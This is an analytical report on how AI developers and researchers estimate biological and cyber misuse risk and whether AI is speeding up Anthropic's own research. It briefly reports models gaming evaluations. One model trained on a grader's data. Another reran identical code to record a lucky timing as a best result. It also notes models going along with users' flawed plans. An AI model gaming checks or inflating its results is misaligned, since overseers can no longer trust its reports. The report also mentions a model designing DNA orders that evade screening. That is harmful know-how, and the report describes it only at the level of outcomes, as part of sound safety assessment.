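After seeing the 2025 results, the panel expected little change soon. Its median forecast for the AI group was 7% if the trial took place in 2026 and 11% if it took place in 2030. The forecasters had greatly overestimated how well AI would do in the laboratory, and they may now be underestimating it.

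### Do the 2025 results apply to newer models?

A long trial is partly out of date by the time it ends. A co-author of the Active Site trial, writing for METR (2026), notes that developers released four new leading models during the trial. Participants with AI were given new models as they came out, but they got GPT-5 with about two weeks left and Claude Opus 4.1 only in the final week.

But the age of the models does not explain why the trial's results differed so much from the test scores. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) studied novices who used models of about the same age, including o3 and Claude Opus 4, to solve computer-based biology problems. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87. They also beat experts without AI on three of the four tests that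 allowed the comparison. The study was small, with groups of 10 and 47 people, but even the low end of the interval is a large effect.

Similar models therefore helped novices a great deal with questions but gave them little measurable help in finishing laboratory work. The novices also did not use the models as well as they could have. Models working alone often scored higher than the novices using them. In the Active Site trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph of a failed experiment might have helped a model to diagnose it. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because video can show manual technique better than text can.

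In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026) re-examined the participants' notebooks and conversations with AI, and attributed the lack of uplift partly to the models. In the DNA task, people had to choose the right pieces before joining them in the laboratory. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the AI group as requesting the correct materials, but only 12 finished the task, which suggested that most of them lacked the manual skill.

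But many of the 56 had requested several pieces, including wrong ones. According to the notebooks, only 29 people used a combination and method in their final attempt that could have worked. The success rate at the manual stage was therefore as high as 41% (12 of 29), rather than 21% (12 of 56). Rodriguez and colleagues found that the 2025 models made several important mistakes that 2026 models no longer make, and did much worse on badly written questions.

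By a rough calculation, better advice might have doubled the AI group's success rate on the DNA task. Sixty of the group's 77 people requested materials for it. If all 60 had chosen correctly and 41% of them had then succeeded, about 25 people, or 32% of the group, would have completed the task. This estimate is generous, because people who chose correctly were probably better at the manual work too. Fixing the DNA task alone also could not have raised the share of people who completed all three tasks above 18%, because only 18% of the group succeeded at producing a virus.

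The success rate in a repeat of the trial could therefore easily exceed the 7% that forecasters expect for 2026. It could reach the 25% in their more worrying scenario only if AI also helped novices with other parts of the work.

Newer models still have trouble adapting laboratory procedures. *BenchBench-Protocol* (Sivakumar, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 149 changes that scientists had made to published procedures during real experiments. Claude Opus 5 scored highest, at 59.2%, and the others scored between 34.1% and 47.1%. The test grades written answers, so it does not measure how well a novice would carry them out.

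Novices also do not represent everyone who might misuse AI. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that people with basic university training in biology may benefit more, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. The Active Site trial found no clear sign that prior experience changed how much AI helped with growing cells, but it excluded anyone with much laboratory experience.

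More frequent trials would help, and the METR essay proposes running them about every six months, with quicker tests in between. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four over a year, but much of that went into designing it and recruiting participants. Adding another model to an existing trial would be comparatively simple.

### How Anthropic judged Claude Mythos 5

Developers cannot wait for a new trial every time they finish a model. Anthropic's June 2026 *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 shows how one company made a decision without a new trial. Both share the same underlying model. Fable 5 has extra safeguards and is for general use, while Anthropic initially limited Mythos 5 to a few trusted partners.

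Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one if it can significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use known weapons capable of catastrophic damage. Anthropic was not certain that Mythos 5 could do this, but treated it as if it could. A model reaches the higher threshold if it can replace the rare specialists whose expertise is currently the main barrier to developing new weapons.

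Mythos 5 scored 56% on the Virology Capabilities Test, compared with an expert average of 22.1%. This would have been striking a year earlier, but it added little new information by June 2026, because o3 had already matched the best human team and Anthropic's previous Mythos model had scored 57%. Raising a risk estimate again because of this score would count the same evidence twice.

The strongest evidence that Mythos 5 had reached the higher threshold came from a defensive exercise in which six teams used the model to plan how to protect a crop from an engineered disease. Each team paired a biologist with a specialist in using AI, and three of the six biologists were experts in plant disease. Two of the three teams without a plant disease expert produced better plans than all three teams that had one. Graders estimated that the plans would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without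 AI, but the teams finished in 16 hours.

Anthropic took this as a sign that the model had cancelled out the specialists' advantage. That may be right, but there were only six teams. If specialist knowledge made no difference, non-specialists would take the top two places by chance one time in five, and they could still do so by luck if specialists kept a modest advantage. Because every team had the model, the exercise could not show how large the specialists' advantage would have been without it.

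Other results showed weaknesses in the model. Expert testers found that it was good at recombining published knowledge but rarely produced truly new ideas. It tended to accept a user's flawed plan, even when it had noticed the flaws, and to miss how errors build up over a long project. Anthropic could not check in a laboratory whether the model's biological designs would work.

Anthropic then used general evidence to interpret its own tests. It gave less weight to impressive results from short exercises, arguing that AI abilities in real use tend to lag behind results on well-defined tests and that getting the best scientific work out of a model still takes a lot of expertise. It concluded that Mythos 5 was near the higher threshold but had not crossed it, and said this judgement was much less clear than for earlier models.

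The Active Site trial supports the general point, since models that excelled on tests gave novices little measurable help in finishing the work. But Anthropic's higher threshold is about well-resourced teams, which might turn a model's knowledge into results much more easily. Anthropic acknowledges that it knows the lag between test performance and practical results best from software engineering. It may be right to expect a lag in biology too, but it doesn't say how large, so someone could use it to dismiss almost any alarming test result.

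The threshold only partly determined Anthropic's precautions. Anthropic thought Mythos 5 could probably speed up expert teams developing new biological weapons and make them more likely to succeed. It therefore released Fable 5 with new filters on advanced biology and planned to give only vetted users access to the full biological abilities. It judged the remaining risk low, but higher than for any previous model. It also warned that a determined state might be able to steal the unprotected model.

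### Forecasting the effect of safeguards

Experts in the 2025 forecasting study also estimated how much safeguards would help. In the scenario where AI enabled half of non-experts to synthesise influenza, the median expert's risk estimate rose from 0.3% to 1.25%. It fell back to 0.4% assuming two kinds of safeguard. First, AI companies would keep their leading models proprietary, so nobody could download and alter them, and would protect them against attempts to bypass their safeguards. Second, the law in major economies would require companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders.

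Developers control some of the safeguards, which together removed about nine-tenths of the increase. The METR essay recommends building safeguards before a trial shows they are needed, because recent filters probably took months to develop.

But no company can claim the whole reduction. The forecast assumes that every leading model has protections, so a single capable model without them would weaken the effect of the others' protections. It also assumes that major economies regulate orders of synthetic DNA. In November 2026, Homeland Security Newswire listed a report in *Science* that the United States had imposed new rules on these orders.

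Tests of models can also show whether safeguards are as strong as the forecasters assumed. In the computer-based study by Zhang and colleagues, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting information with potentially dangerous uses, despite the models' safeguards. This suggests that the safeguards on 2025 models were weak, but it does not prove that they failed, because much of that information also has legitimate uses.

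Anthropic tested the other kind of safeguard, screening of DNA orders, by checking whether Mythos 5 could design orders that would pass it. For 2 of 10 pathogens, the model produced workable designs that evaded at least one screening method. Anthropic's lowest threshold for concern is success on all 10. If a later model reached that threshold, a developer could no longer rely on the 0.4% estimate, because that estimate assumes screening works.

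## Turning a model's test scores into a probability of harm

Anthropic could place Mythos 5 near its higher biological threshold without estimating how likely an attack was or how many people it might kill. Researchers at SaferAI, which works on AI risk management, have tried to make such estimates by adapting the nuclear industry's methods. They divide an attack into stages and ask experts how a model with a given test score would change each one.

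### From an attack to an annual loss

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* sets out the procedure, with cyberattacks as the main example. Analysts first choose scenarios, each combining a type of attacker, a type of target and a method of attack. SaferAI's lists of these allowed 560 combinations. The researchers dropped implausible ones, such as amateurs attacking well-guarded defence systems, and favoured those common in the past.

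They then break each scenario into factors that an expert can estimate separately:

expected annual damage = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × probability of success × damage per success

The analysts divide the probability of success into stages using MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of hackers' methods. It lists 14 kinds of objective, such as getting into a network or moving between its computers. If every stage is necessary, the analysts estimate each stage's probability given that the previous stage succeeded, then multiply these probabilities. If an attacker can try two independent routes through a stage, with probabilities p and q of working, the chance that at least one works is p + q − pq.

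Each factor needs a baseline value for a world without AI. The researchers take these values from crime statistics and case studies, and a specialist reviews them. To test the review, the researchers falsified 3 of the 12 probabilities in one model, and the specialist objected to all three. So a reviewer can catch large errors, but the test doesn't show that the remaining values are right.

Analysts next choose a benchmark as an indicator for each factor. The benchmark should be relevant to the factor and include tasks that the best models still fail, and the analysts must be able to rank its tasks by difficulty. Experts look at one task and assume it is the hardest that an AI model can reliably solve. They then estimate the factor for attackers who have that model, giving a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies in that range. Repeating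 this for about five tasks produces a scale that converts test results into estimates. A developer with a new model can look up the model's result on the scale without reconvening the experts.

Finally, a computer combines the experts' distributions through many random draws, as in NUREG-1150. Multiplying the best guesses would be quicker, but a best guess is often lower than the average. For quantities such as damage, SaferAI uses a distribution whose mean is

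(lowest value + 4 × best guess + highest value) / 6

If an attack most likely costs $1 million but could cost anything from $0.5 million to $6 million, the mean is $1.75 million.

### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that, without AI, criminals make 200 ransomware attempts a year against some group of companies. They get into a company's network in 20% of attempts, and once inside they lock its files 25% of the time. Experts estimate the same three numbers for criminals using an AI model that can solve medium or hard benchmark tasks.

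| | No AI | Solves medium tasks | Solves hard tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | 200 | 240 | 300 |
| Gets into the network | 20% | 25% | 30% |
| Locks the files, once inside | 25% | 30% | 40% |
| Damage per success | $1 million | $1 million | $1.2 million |
| Successes per year | 10 | 18 | 36 |
| Expected annual damage | $10 million | $18 million | $43.2 million |

In the last column, every factor is less than twice its baseline, but the total is more than four times its baseline. Small errors in the factors compound in the same way.

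The example also assumes, as SaferAI's models do, that every attacker has unrestricted use of the AI. If a developer's safeguards stopped three-quarters of otherwise similar attackers from using it, the increase would shrink from $33.2 million to $8.3 million. The result therefore depends as much on tests of those safeguards as on tests of the AI's hacking skill.

Correlation between the stages can change the total too. Suppose half the companies have weak security and half have strong security. With the most capable model, criminals get into 50% of the weak companies and 10% of the strong ones. Once inside, a typical attacker can lock the files at 60% of the weak companies and 20% of the strong ones. Averaged across companies, the two probabilities are still 30% and 40%. But the chance of passing both stages is 30% at a weak company and 2% at a strong one, which averages 16%, rather than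 the 12% we get by multiplying the averages. The result is 48 successful attacks a year and $57.6 million in damage, a third more than before.

An expert can allow for this by answering exactly the question SaferAI asks, which is how often attackers succeed at a stage after passing the previous one. Most of the companies that attackers have already got into are weak, so the right answer is 53%. An expert who pictures an average company and says 40% will make the total too low.

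Disagreement between experts has the same effect. Suppose one expert gives probabilities of 50% and 60% for two stages, and another gives 10% and 20%. Averaging their answers for each stage and then multiplying gives 12%, while multiplying each expert's answers first and then averaging gives 16%. SaferAI's simulation takes all the values in each draw from a single expert, so one expert's high answers stay together.

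### The Cybench pilot

*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial of the elicitation in a two-hour online workshop using Cybench, a set of 40 hacking competition tasks. In the scenario, a criminal group uses targeted emails to get into a large company, installs malware, and steals data or demands a ransom. The experts estimated only the probability that the group would succeed in developing and deploying the malware, assuming its emails had worked. Professional forecasters in another study had put this probability at 25% without AI.

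The researchers invited 20 specialists and 11 accepted, but two could not attend and two left after an hour. The researchers excluded two more who had misread the question, which left five people's answers for the three hardest tasks. Following the IDEA protocol, participants had seven and a half minutes to study each task and make a private estimate, five minutes to discuss it in their group, and two and a half minutes to revise. The table shows each group's average final estimate.

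| Hardest task the AI can solve | Fastest human team | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| It Has Begun | 7 minutes | 28% | 27% |
| Network Tools | 42 minutes | 42% | 28% |
| Unbreakable | 2 hours 3 minutes | 39% | 30% |
| Just Another Pickle Jail | 4 hours 4 minutes | 58% | 33% |
| Frog WAF | 5 hours 30 minutes | 72% | 38% |

For the hardest task, Group A thought AI would nearly triple the criminals' chance of success, while Group B thought AI would raise it by about half. Group A reasoned that many criminal groups lack technical skill, so a model that could solve such problems would help them a great deal. Group B saw the tasks as isolated puzzles, unlike the messy work of building malware that works in a real network. The groups disagree about what Cybench results mean, so more of those results cannot settle the disagreement. Murray and colleagues recommend tests closer to the real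 harm, such as uplift studies.

The pilot's five participants gave something closer to two independent opinions than five. On the last task, both members of Group B answered 38%, and the three members of Group A answered between 70% and 75%. The groups' private estimates had already diverged by the second task, after a single discussion. With so few people, nobody can tell whether the groups differed because of who was in them or because members influenced one another.

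Participants also pointed out faults in the design. Seeing the tasks in order of difficulty made some feel they should raise their estimate each time. They had to guess how strong the company's defences were, how long the criminals had, and whether the AI could solve a task consistently or only once. Some tasks take people a long time because they are tedious, which may be why Group A gave a slightly lower estimate for Unbreakable than for Network Tools, although Unbreakable took the fastest human team about three times as long.

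### Nine models of cyberattacks

Later that year, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied the whole method to nine scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. The team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. They estimated a single scenario, ransomware attacks on small businesses, which required 50 sets of estimates from each expert. According to *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, SaferAI's summary of the project, this cost $10,000 and took eight weeks.

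For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer as five simulated experts with different backgrounds in cybersecurity. A human specialist checked the answers for implausible values.

In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI available in late 2025 increased expected damage. The largest proportional increase was in amateur phishing, because AI can research targets and write emails tailored to them. The models also predicted much more damage from an AI that could solve every task in the benchmarks. In some scenarios AI mainly led to more attacks, and in others it made attacks more successful or more costly.

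The ransomware model also shows how AI might change which defences matter most. Without AI, attackers were more likely to fail at gaining extra privileges on a computer than at moving to other computers in the network. With the AI of late 2025, the reverse was true.

In the remaining two scenarios, espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies, AI seemed to reduce expected damage. The simulated experts argued that current AI tools could mislead skilled attackers and slow them down. But part of the decrease came from their ranges, which were often narrower and more symmetrical than the baseline's. Suppose the baseline is the earlier damage range of $0.5 million to $6 million, with a best guess of $1 million and a mean of $1.75 million. If a simulated expert raises the best guess to $1.1 million but gives a range of $0.5 million to $1.7 million, the mean falls to $1.1 million. The model's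 expected damage falls by 37%, even though the expert thinks the typical attack will do more damage.

### AI systems as simulated experts

Murray and colleagues compared estimates from people and simulated experts for the small-business ransomware scenario. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human estimates on average and never more than 15% away. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were often lower, by up to 70%. These differences compound when the estimates are multiplied together. If the simulated experts' figures for attackers, attempts and damage were each half the human figures, their total would be one-eighth as large. The two groups' estimates of how much AI increased total risk sometimes differed by more than a factor of ten.

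The simulated experts sometimes gave a lower risk for an AI that could solve a harder task, even though it could also solve all the easier ones. People also made odd judgements. One gave AI-assisted attackers a value that was a third of the baseline without AI, and another gave the same answer for every task.

In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) repeated the Cybench pilot with panels of five simulated experts. Fritz had also worked on SaferAI's cyber models. The GPT-5.1 panel's estimates differed from Group A's by an average of 5.0 percentage points, while the two human groups differed from each other by 16.6. This agreement doesn't show that Group A was right. A panel using Claude Opus 4.1 differed from Group A by 12.8 points and generally gave higher estimates. SaferAI's own simulated experts had resembled the more cautious humans. The choice of AI model can therefore determine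 which human experts a simulated panel agrees with when the humans disagree.

Giving one AI model several characters adds little variety. In a rerun of the ransomware study, different characters on the same model differed by 2.4 points in the first round, while the same character on different models differed by 4.8. After the panels received feedback, the gap between characters shrank to 0.5 points and the gap between models to 4.4. Five characters on one model are therefore much closer to one expert than to five. An analyst who wants to see the uncertainty should use models from several developers.

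Lorenz and Fritz also tested simulated experts on questions with known answers. They hid an AI system's score on a cybersecurity benchmark and asked the panel to estimate it from other systems' scores. For the two leading models they tested, the average error was between 4.5 and 6.1 points, depending on the benchmark. But the panelists' plausible ranges contained the true score only 39% to 80% of the time. The test also didn't cover how benchmark scores relate to harm, which the experts in the pilot disagreed about.

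The best argument for simulated experts is that researchers can read their reasoning, fix a question and ask it again, whereas reconvening a human panel to fix one question could take weeks. According to the briefing in the ransomware study, 30% of victims paid, and the average payment was $550,000. The question was about the size of a payment when a victim did pay. But in each AI panel, four of the five characters started from $165,000, the average across all victims, including those who paid nothing. Lorenz and Fritz found the misunderstanding by reading the rationales, then reworded the question and ran it again. GPT-5.1's answers then came within 6% of the human median.

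### From a laboratory result to expected deaths

There are far fewer past biological attacks from which to set a baseline. In a report for the research organisation GovAI, Righetti combines these few cases with expert elicitation and reference classes, which are groups of comparable past events whose frequency gives a starting estimate.

The report's main result, according to GovAI's summary, is that the annual probability of an epidemic caused by a lone terrorist might rise from 0.1% to 0.6% if two conditions hold. AI must enable another 10% of science and engineering undergraduates to synthesise a virus as complex as influenza, and a study of whether AI helps with the operational side of an attack must produce a significant result. This sixfold increase is close to the fivefold increase that the experts in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* expected under different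 conditions.

Righetti equates the increase to about 10,000 expected deaths a year, or $120 billion in damage. Dividing 10,000 by the extra 0.5% gives an average of 2 million deaths per epidemic. The estimate therefore depends as much on how deadly such an epidemic would be as on what AI can do. If the average were 100,000 deaths, the same increase in probability would mean 500 expected deaths a year.

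Specialists and forecasters who reviewed the report gave similar median estimates, but all of them were very uncertain. Judging by the Active Site trial, the models of 2025 probably did not meet the first condition. A model's good score on a written virology test does not justify applying the sixfold increase, because Righetti's condition is about what people can do in a laboratory.

### Predicting uplift without a new trial

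To avoid running a new human trial for every model, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose using earlier trials to predict the results of new ones. They define uplift as people's performance with AI divided by their performance without it, and suggest fitting a formula of this form:

uplift = β₁ × score on benchmark 1 + β₂ × score on benchmark 2 + …

Past trials would determine the coefficients β₁, β₂ and so on, which are how much uplift changes with each score. A developer would then enter a new model's benchmark scores and get a predicted uplift. The developer would run another human trial only as an occasional check, or when the prediction passed a limit set in advance. In a SaferAI risk model, such a prediction could replace some of the experts' guesses about a stage.

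The proposal needs much more data than exists in biology so far. Similar models had an uplift of 0.79 in the Active Site trial but 4.16 in Zhang and colleagues' computer-based study, so a formula fitted to computer-based tasks would have overestimated success in the laboratory about fivefold. A formula for laboratory work would need several expensive laboratory trials, using models of different ability. Benchmark scores also tend to rise together, which makes it hard to tell which of them predicts uplift.

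An uplift ratio also becomes infinite when nobody can do a task without AI and some people can do it with AI. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a warning that deserves the closest scrutiny, but an ordinary regression cannot include an infinite value. The formula would have to leave out the cases that matter most or measure uplift differently, such as by the difference in success rates.

### Risks that nobody has listed

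SaferAI chose its scenarios partly because similar attacks had happened before. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) use the term "Lucretius problem" for the tendency to infer future risks only from past ones. They divide possible catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined but not seen, and those that nobody has imagined. They propose continually imagining new catastrophes, which moves them from the third group to the second.

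One team would write detailed stories of AI catastrophes, including what caused them and what might have limited the damage. Insurance underwriters, working independently of that team, would then estimate each story's probability and cost, so that the people who invented a disaster do not also judge how likely it is. Decision-makers would combine the results, and the process would repeat.

American terrorism insurance provides a precedent. A government programme asked insurers to estimate their losses from an imaginary car bomb that spread radioactive material over part of Atlanta, and specified the street corner, time and wind direction. Insurers had no past losses from such an attack to draw on, but knew which buildings and workers they covered in the area.

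The simplest mathematical model is a compound Poisson process, in which each event causes a loss drawn from a distribution. The expected annual loss is the yearly rate of events multiplied by the average loss per event. Suppose familiar cyberattacks of some kind happen twice a year and cost $5 million each, for an expected loss of $10 million a year. The writers then describe an attack that would cost $50 billion, and the underwriters expect it once in 1,000 years. This adds $50 million a year, bringing the total to $60 million, six times the estimate based on past events alone.

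But if the underwriters had estimated once in 10,000 years, the new scenario would have added only $5 million, and they have no record to help them choose between the two rates. Detailed stories can also mislead, because each added detail makes a story more vivid but less likely to come true exactly as written. Underwriters need to price the whole class of similar events and avoid counting that class again when they consider another story. Carpenter and colleagues accept that their process cannot remove all the ambiguity, but argue that it could also reduce excessive pessimism, because a vague fear may seem less likely once someone has to explain how it would happen.

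### Objections and replies

All these methods can be criticised for false precision, and SaferAI's researchers say that nobody should base decisions on their exact figures yet. They still defend using numbers, because two experts can both call a risk "significant" and mean different things, and numbers make such disagreements visible. They point to WASH-1400, the first major probabilistic study of nuclear reactor safety, published in 1975. Regulators partly rejected its findings in 1979, but it had identified seemingly minor faults as a major source of risk, and such faults started the Three Mile Island accident that year.

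That is a good reason to build the models, but it doesn't show that their totals are accurate, and SaferAI has not yet checked those totals against real cyberattacks. Its researchers suggest publishing predictions before uplift studies begin, and looking in security companies' data for the changes the models predict. The security data will be harder to interpret because AI and cybercrime are both changing quickly.

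Saturated benchmarks are a more immediate problem. SaferAI based its estimates for late 2025 on an AI that could solve 55% of Cybench, but the best score had reached 82% by the end of that year. Once models can solve every task, the benchmark gives the same estimate for all of them, even if their abilities differ widely. The researchers plan to add incident data and more realistic tests, such as attacks on simulated networks. But the experts' answers refer to particular benchmark tasks, so each new test means questioning experts again. Because experts are scarce, this makes it more tempting to use simulated ones, which are least reliable on the quantities that people also find hardest to estimate.

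A critic argued in the comments on *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment* that the models omit considerations that could completely change the answer. If attacks become more profitable, more criminals will attempt them, and if losses grow, companies will improve their defences. In the worked example, AI raises the chance that an attempt succeeds from 5% to 12%. If attempts rose in the same proportion, there would be 480 a year instead of 300, and the damage would be $69 million. If defenders instead cut both stage probabilities by a third, the damage would be $19 million. SaferAI replied that modelling such reactions would require experts to estimate more quantities, and that poor estimates could make the result worse.

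The critic would prefer to describe the AI model to experts and ask them directly for the expected annual damage, because they could then take such reactions into account. The critic added that if experts agree on every stage but disagree about the total, the analysts' choice of model is hiding the disagreement. SaferAI replied that experts find narrow questions easier and may each imagine a different attack when asked broad ones. It cited older research in favour of dividing questions up, but acknowledged that it had not compared the two approaches for AI risk. Asking the nine ransomware experts one more question, about the total annual damage, would have been an easy way to start.

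## Anthropic and Google DeepMind: is AI speeding up their own progress?

Forecasts of when a developer will reach a dangerous level of capability depend on its rate of progress, and AI could change that rate. Developers already use their models to write code and run experiments. If AI takes over much of the research as well, each model could help build a better one sooner.

If AI speeds up a developer's progress, safeguards could fall behind. In an earlier example, a developer whose best model managed 8-hour tasks would reach a threshold of 32 hours in 14 months. At twice the pace, it would take seven months. A safeguard that takes ten months to build would then be ready three months late instead of four months early.

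In 2026, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each looked for signs that AI had begun to speed up their progress. Each found that its new model was above the company's own trend but concluded that AI was not the reason.

### What Anthropic counts as dramatic acceleration

Anthropic set out its reasoning in April, in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, has a threshold for automated research. A model crosses it if it can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if it dramatically accelerates AI progress, for example by doubling the pace.

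Only acceleration caused by AI counts toward the threshold. If Anthropic doubled its pace by buying more chips, that would not count, because more chips don't create a feedback loop. Doubling how much code each employee writes wouldn't be enough. Anthropic expects diminishing returns to research effort, so it thinks doubling the pace of progress would take far more than doubling productivity.

Anthropic first measures the overall pace of progress. It argues that if the pace hasn't risen, AI is probably not speeding things up. This is usually right, but AI could be contributing a lot even at a steady pace if other sources of progress were declining. Suppose progress would have slowed by a third because researchers had used up the easy ideas, but AI multiplied the remaining pace by 1.5. The overall pace would be unchanged, and the company would already depend on AI to maintain it.

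Anthropic used to rule out the risk with a set of automated research tasks, such as speeding up the training of a language model. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview passed the thresholds for four and eight hours of human work on every task with an open-ended score, and the 40-hour threshold on two of the three tasks that have one. The model also found new ways to cheat. In one task, it found the data that the grader would use and trained its forecasting model on them. Anthropic excluded those runs, but nearly all recent models pass these tests, so Anthropic can no longer use them to rule out the risk.

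### One scale for models and benchmarks

That left Anthropic looking for acceleration in a capability index. Such indices use item response theory, which comes from educational testing, where it allows comparisons between students who took different exams. A common form of the model is

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Here C is the capability of the AI model, D is the difficulty of the benchmark, and *a* is how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. A computer searches for the values of C, D and *a* that best fit all the known scores, and it doesn't need a score for every model on every benchmark.

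Suppose *a* is 0.1 for two benchmarks, and the easier one has a difficulty of 150. Model A scores 27% on it, which puts A at 140. Model B scores 73%, which puts B at 160. B also scores 27% on the harder benchmark, so that benchmark must have a difficulty of 170. Model C was run only on the harder benchmark and scores 50%, so it is at 170 too. A and C are 30 points apart, although they share no benchmark.

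The comparison depends entirely on B. If B had happened to score 35% on the harder benchmark instead of 27%, the method would have put both that benchmark and model C at 166.

Scores near the top cause a different problem. Going from 50% to 51% on one of these benchmarks raises the estimate of a model's capability by 0.4 points, while going from 98% to 99% raises it by 7. A single mislabelled answer can therefore change the estimate a lot when a model has solved nearly everything.

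Both problems affect Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to Anthropic, it covers about 300 models (counting the same model with and without extended reasoning as two), mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly Anthropic's own. Few results link the public and private sets, so Anthropic warns that its scores aren't comparable with Epoch AI's. The scarcity of linking results should matter less when Anthropic compares its own models, which have more tests in common. The shortage of hard benchmarks matters more, because most benchmarks in the index are too easy for Mythos Preview, which makes its score especially uncertain.

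### A bend in the trend

Anthropic looks for acceleration in the index scores of its models that set a new company record. It splits this series at one of the models, fits a straight line to each part, and divides the later slope by the earlier one. A ratio of 2 means that the pace has doubled. Anthropic tried splitting the series at each of the three models before Mythos Preview and got ratios from 1.86 to 4.3.

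With the break at Claude Opus 4.5, the index rose by 15.5 points a year before the break and 28.8 after it. With the break at the next model, Claude Opus 4.6, it rose by 15.7 points a year before and 67.4 after, a ratio of 4.3. But Mythos Preview is the only model after this later break, and it appeared two months after Opus 4.6. Over two months, an error of 3 points in its score would change the slope by 18 points a year, which is more than the entire earlier slope. The ratio is therefore very weak evidence that progress had become four times as fast.

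Anthropic repeated the analysis without some families of benchmarks and some groups of models. It also refitted the index at each past release date, using only the data available then, to check whether every new model looks like a break in the trend when it first appears. The bend remained, but its size varied a good deal. Anthropic's published error bars come from refitting the index to random selections of 80% of the benchmarks, so they don't account for any bias in the whole collection towards skills that Mythos Preview is good at. Anthropic names the choice of benchmarks as its greatest uncertainty.

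Even a real bend in the trend has several possible causes. Epoch AI tested whether AI progress in general had accelerated by fitting several kinds of curve to past data and checking how well each predicted data left out of the fit. Three of four measures, including Epoch AI's own index, showed strong evidence of acceleration. The cause seemed to be reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. So a new technique can bend the trend for the whole field, and presumably for one company too. We would expect a bend if AI were speeding up research, but also if researchers had found another good technique or trained a much larger model. The likelihood ratio between these explanations is therefore not far from one, so a bend is only weak evidence for any one of them over the others.

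### Anthropic's case that AI was not the cause

The most direct evidence comes from Anthropic's interviews with the people who did the work. Anthropic concluded from them that the gains came from advances in human research, made without significant help from the AI models of the time. It doesn't describe the advances, because the details are commercially and scientifically sensitive. It says that outside reviewers received more information, but the card's section on outside testing covers the model's performance and doesn't record whether anyone agreed with Anthropic's explanation of the gains.

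AI can also help people reach their own ideas sooner. Suppose a researcher thinks of a better training method without any help, but an AI model wrote the code for the 50 experiments that led up to it. The researcher can truthfully say that the idea was human, even though it may have come months earlier than it would have without AI, and Anthropic's threshold is about the pace of progress.

Anthropic also argues that the bend reflects work done before Mythos Preview existed, so any AI that contributed to it was an earlier model. This is correct, but it means that the trend is not evidence either way about Mythos Preview, and would not have been even if it had stayed perfectly straight. The index can show a model's effect on research only after its successors arrive, when a feedback loop might already be under way.

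Anthropic therefore also looked at what Mythos Preview was doing inside the company. In the first weeks of use, some employees reported that it had made major research contributions on its own. Anthropic followed up each claim and found that the contribution was real but smaller than it first appeared, or of a different kind. Sometimes the model had reliably carried out a plan that a person had specified. Anthropic acknowledges that checking only the positive claims is a form of selection. Such checks can reveal that a success was exaggerated, but they miss any success that nobody noticed.

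Everyday experience counted most in the decision. The company's Responsible Scaling Officer, who makes the final judgement, talked to staff and concluded that the model was not close to replacing researchers, especially senior ones. In one of the card's examples, the model was supposed to make some code faster. After it had finished, it ran about 160 more experiments, mostly reruns of identical code, and recorded an unusually lucky timing as a new best.

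Anthropic also surveyed 18 people. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level research scientist or engineer, and four gave it an even chance of doing so after three months of work on the software around it. Anthropic suspected these numbers would fall if it discussed the question with those five, as had happened with the previous model, but it did not do so this time. It would also have needed to question the sceptics just as closely, because questioning only the five could only have lowered the numbers.

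The model looked somewhat stronger in outside tests. In one, it tried to rediscover the five insights behind an unpublished piece of machine-learning research. It found four, while Opus 4.6 had found two. The testers estimated that an experienced engineer would need several days to a week for the same work. They added that the task was unusually easy to automate because the model could quickly check whether each idea worked.

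### From a fourfold productivity gain to faster progress

The remaining argument rests on a separate survey, in which Anthropic asked technical staff how much more productive Mythos Preview made them than they would be with no AI. The answers varied widely, with a geometric mean of about four, which is what answers of two and eight would give. If research output really had quadrupled, one might think progress had too, which would be far beyond the threshold.

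Anthropic replies that progress also depends on computing power, because researchers have to test ideas in large experiments. Engineers who write code four times as fast still have to wait for the same chips to run those experiments. Anthropic estimates that the current productivity gain speeds up overall progress by less than a factor of two, and that doubling the pace would require a gain roughly ten times as large.

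The card doesn't state the elasticity, but these figures imply one. The calculation that follows is a reconstruction, not Anthropic's own, and assumes a power law:

progress multiplier = productivity gain^ε

Ten times a gain of four is 40. Solving 40^ε = 2 gives ε = ln 2 / ln 40, or about 0.19. The present multiplier is then 4^0.19, or about 1.3. By this calculation, AI was making Anthropic's progress about 30% faster than it would have been without it.

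The conclusion is very sensitive to the exponent.

| Exponent (ε) | Progress multiplier from a fourfold gain | Productivity gain needed to double progress |
|---|---|---|
| 0.19 | 1.3 | 40 times |
| 0.3 | 1.5 | 10 times |
| 0.4 | 1.7 | 5.7 times |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 4 times |

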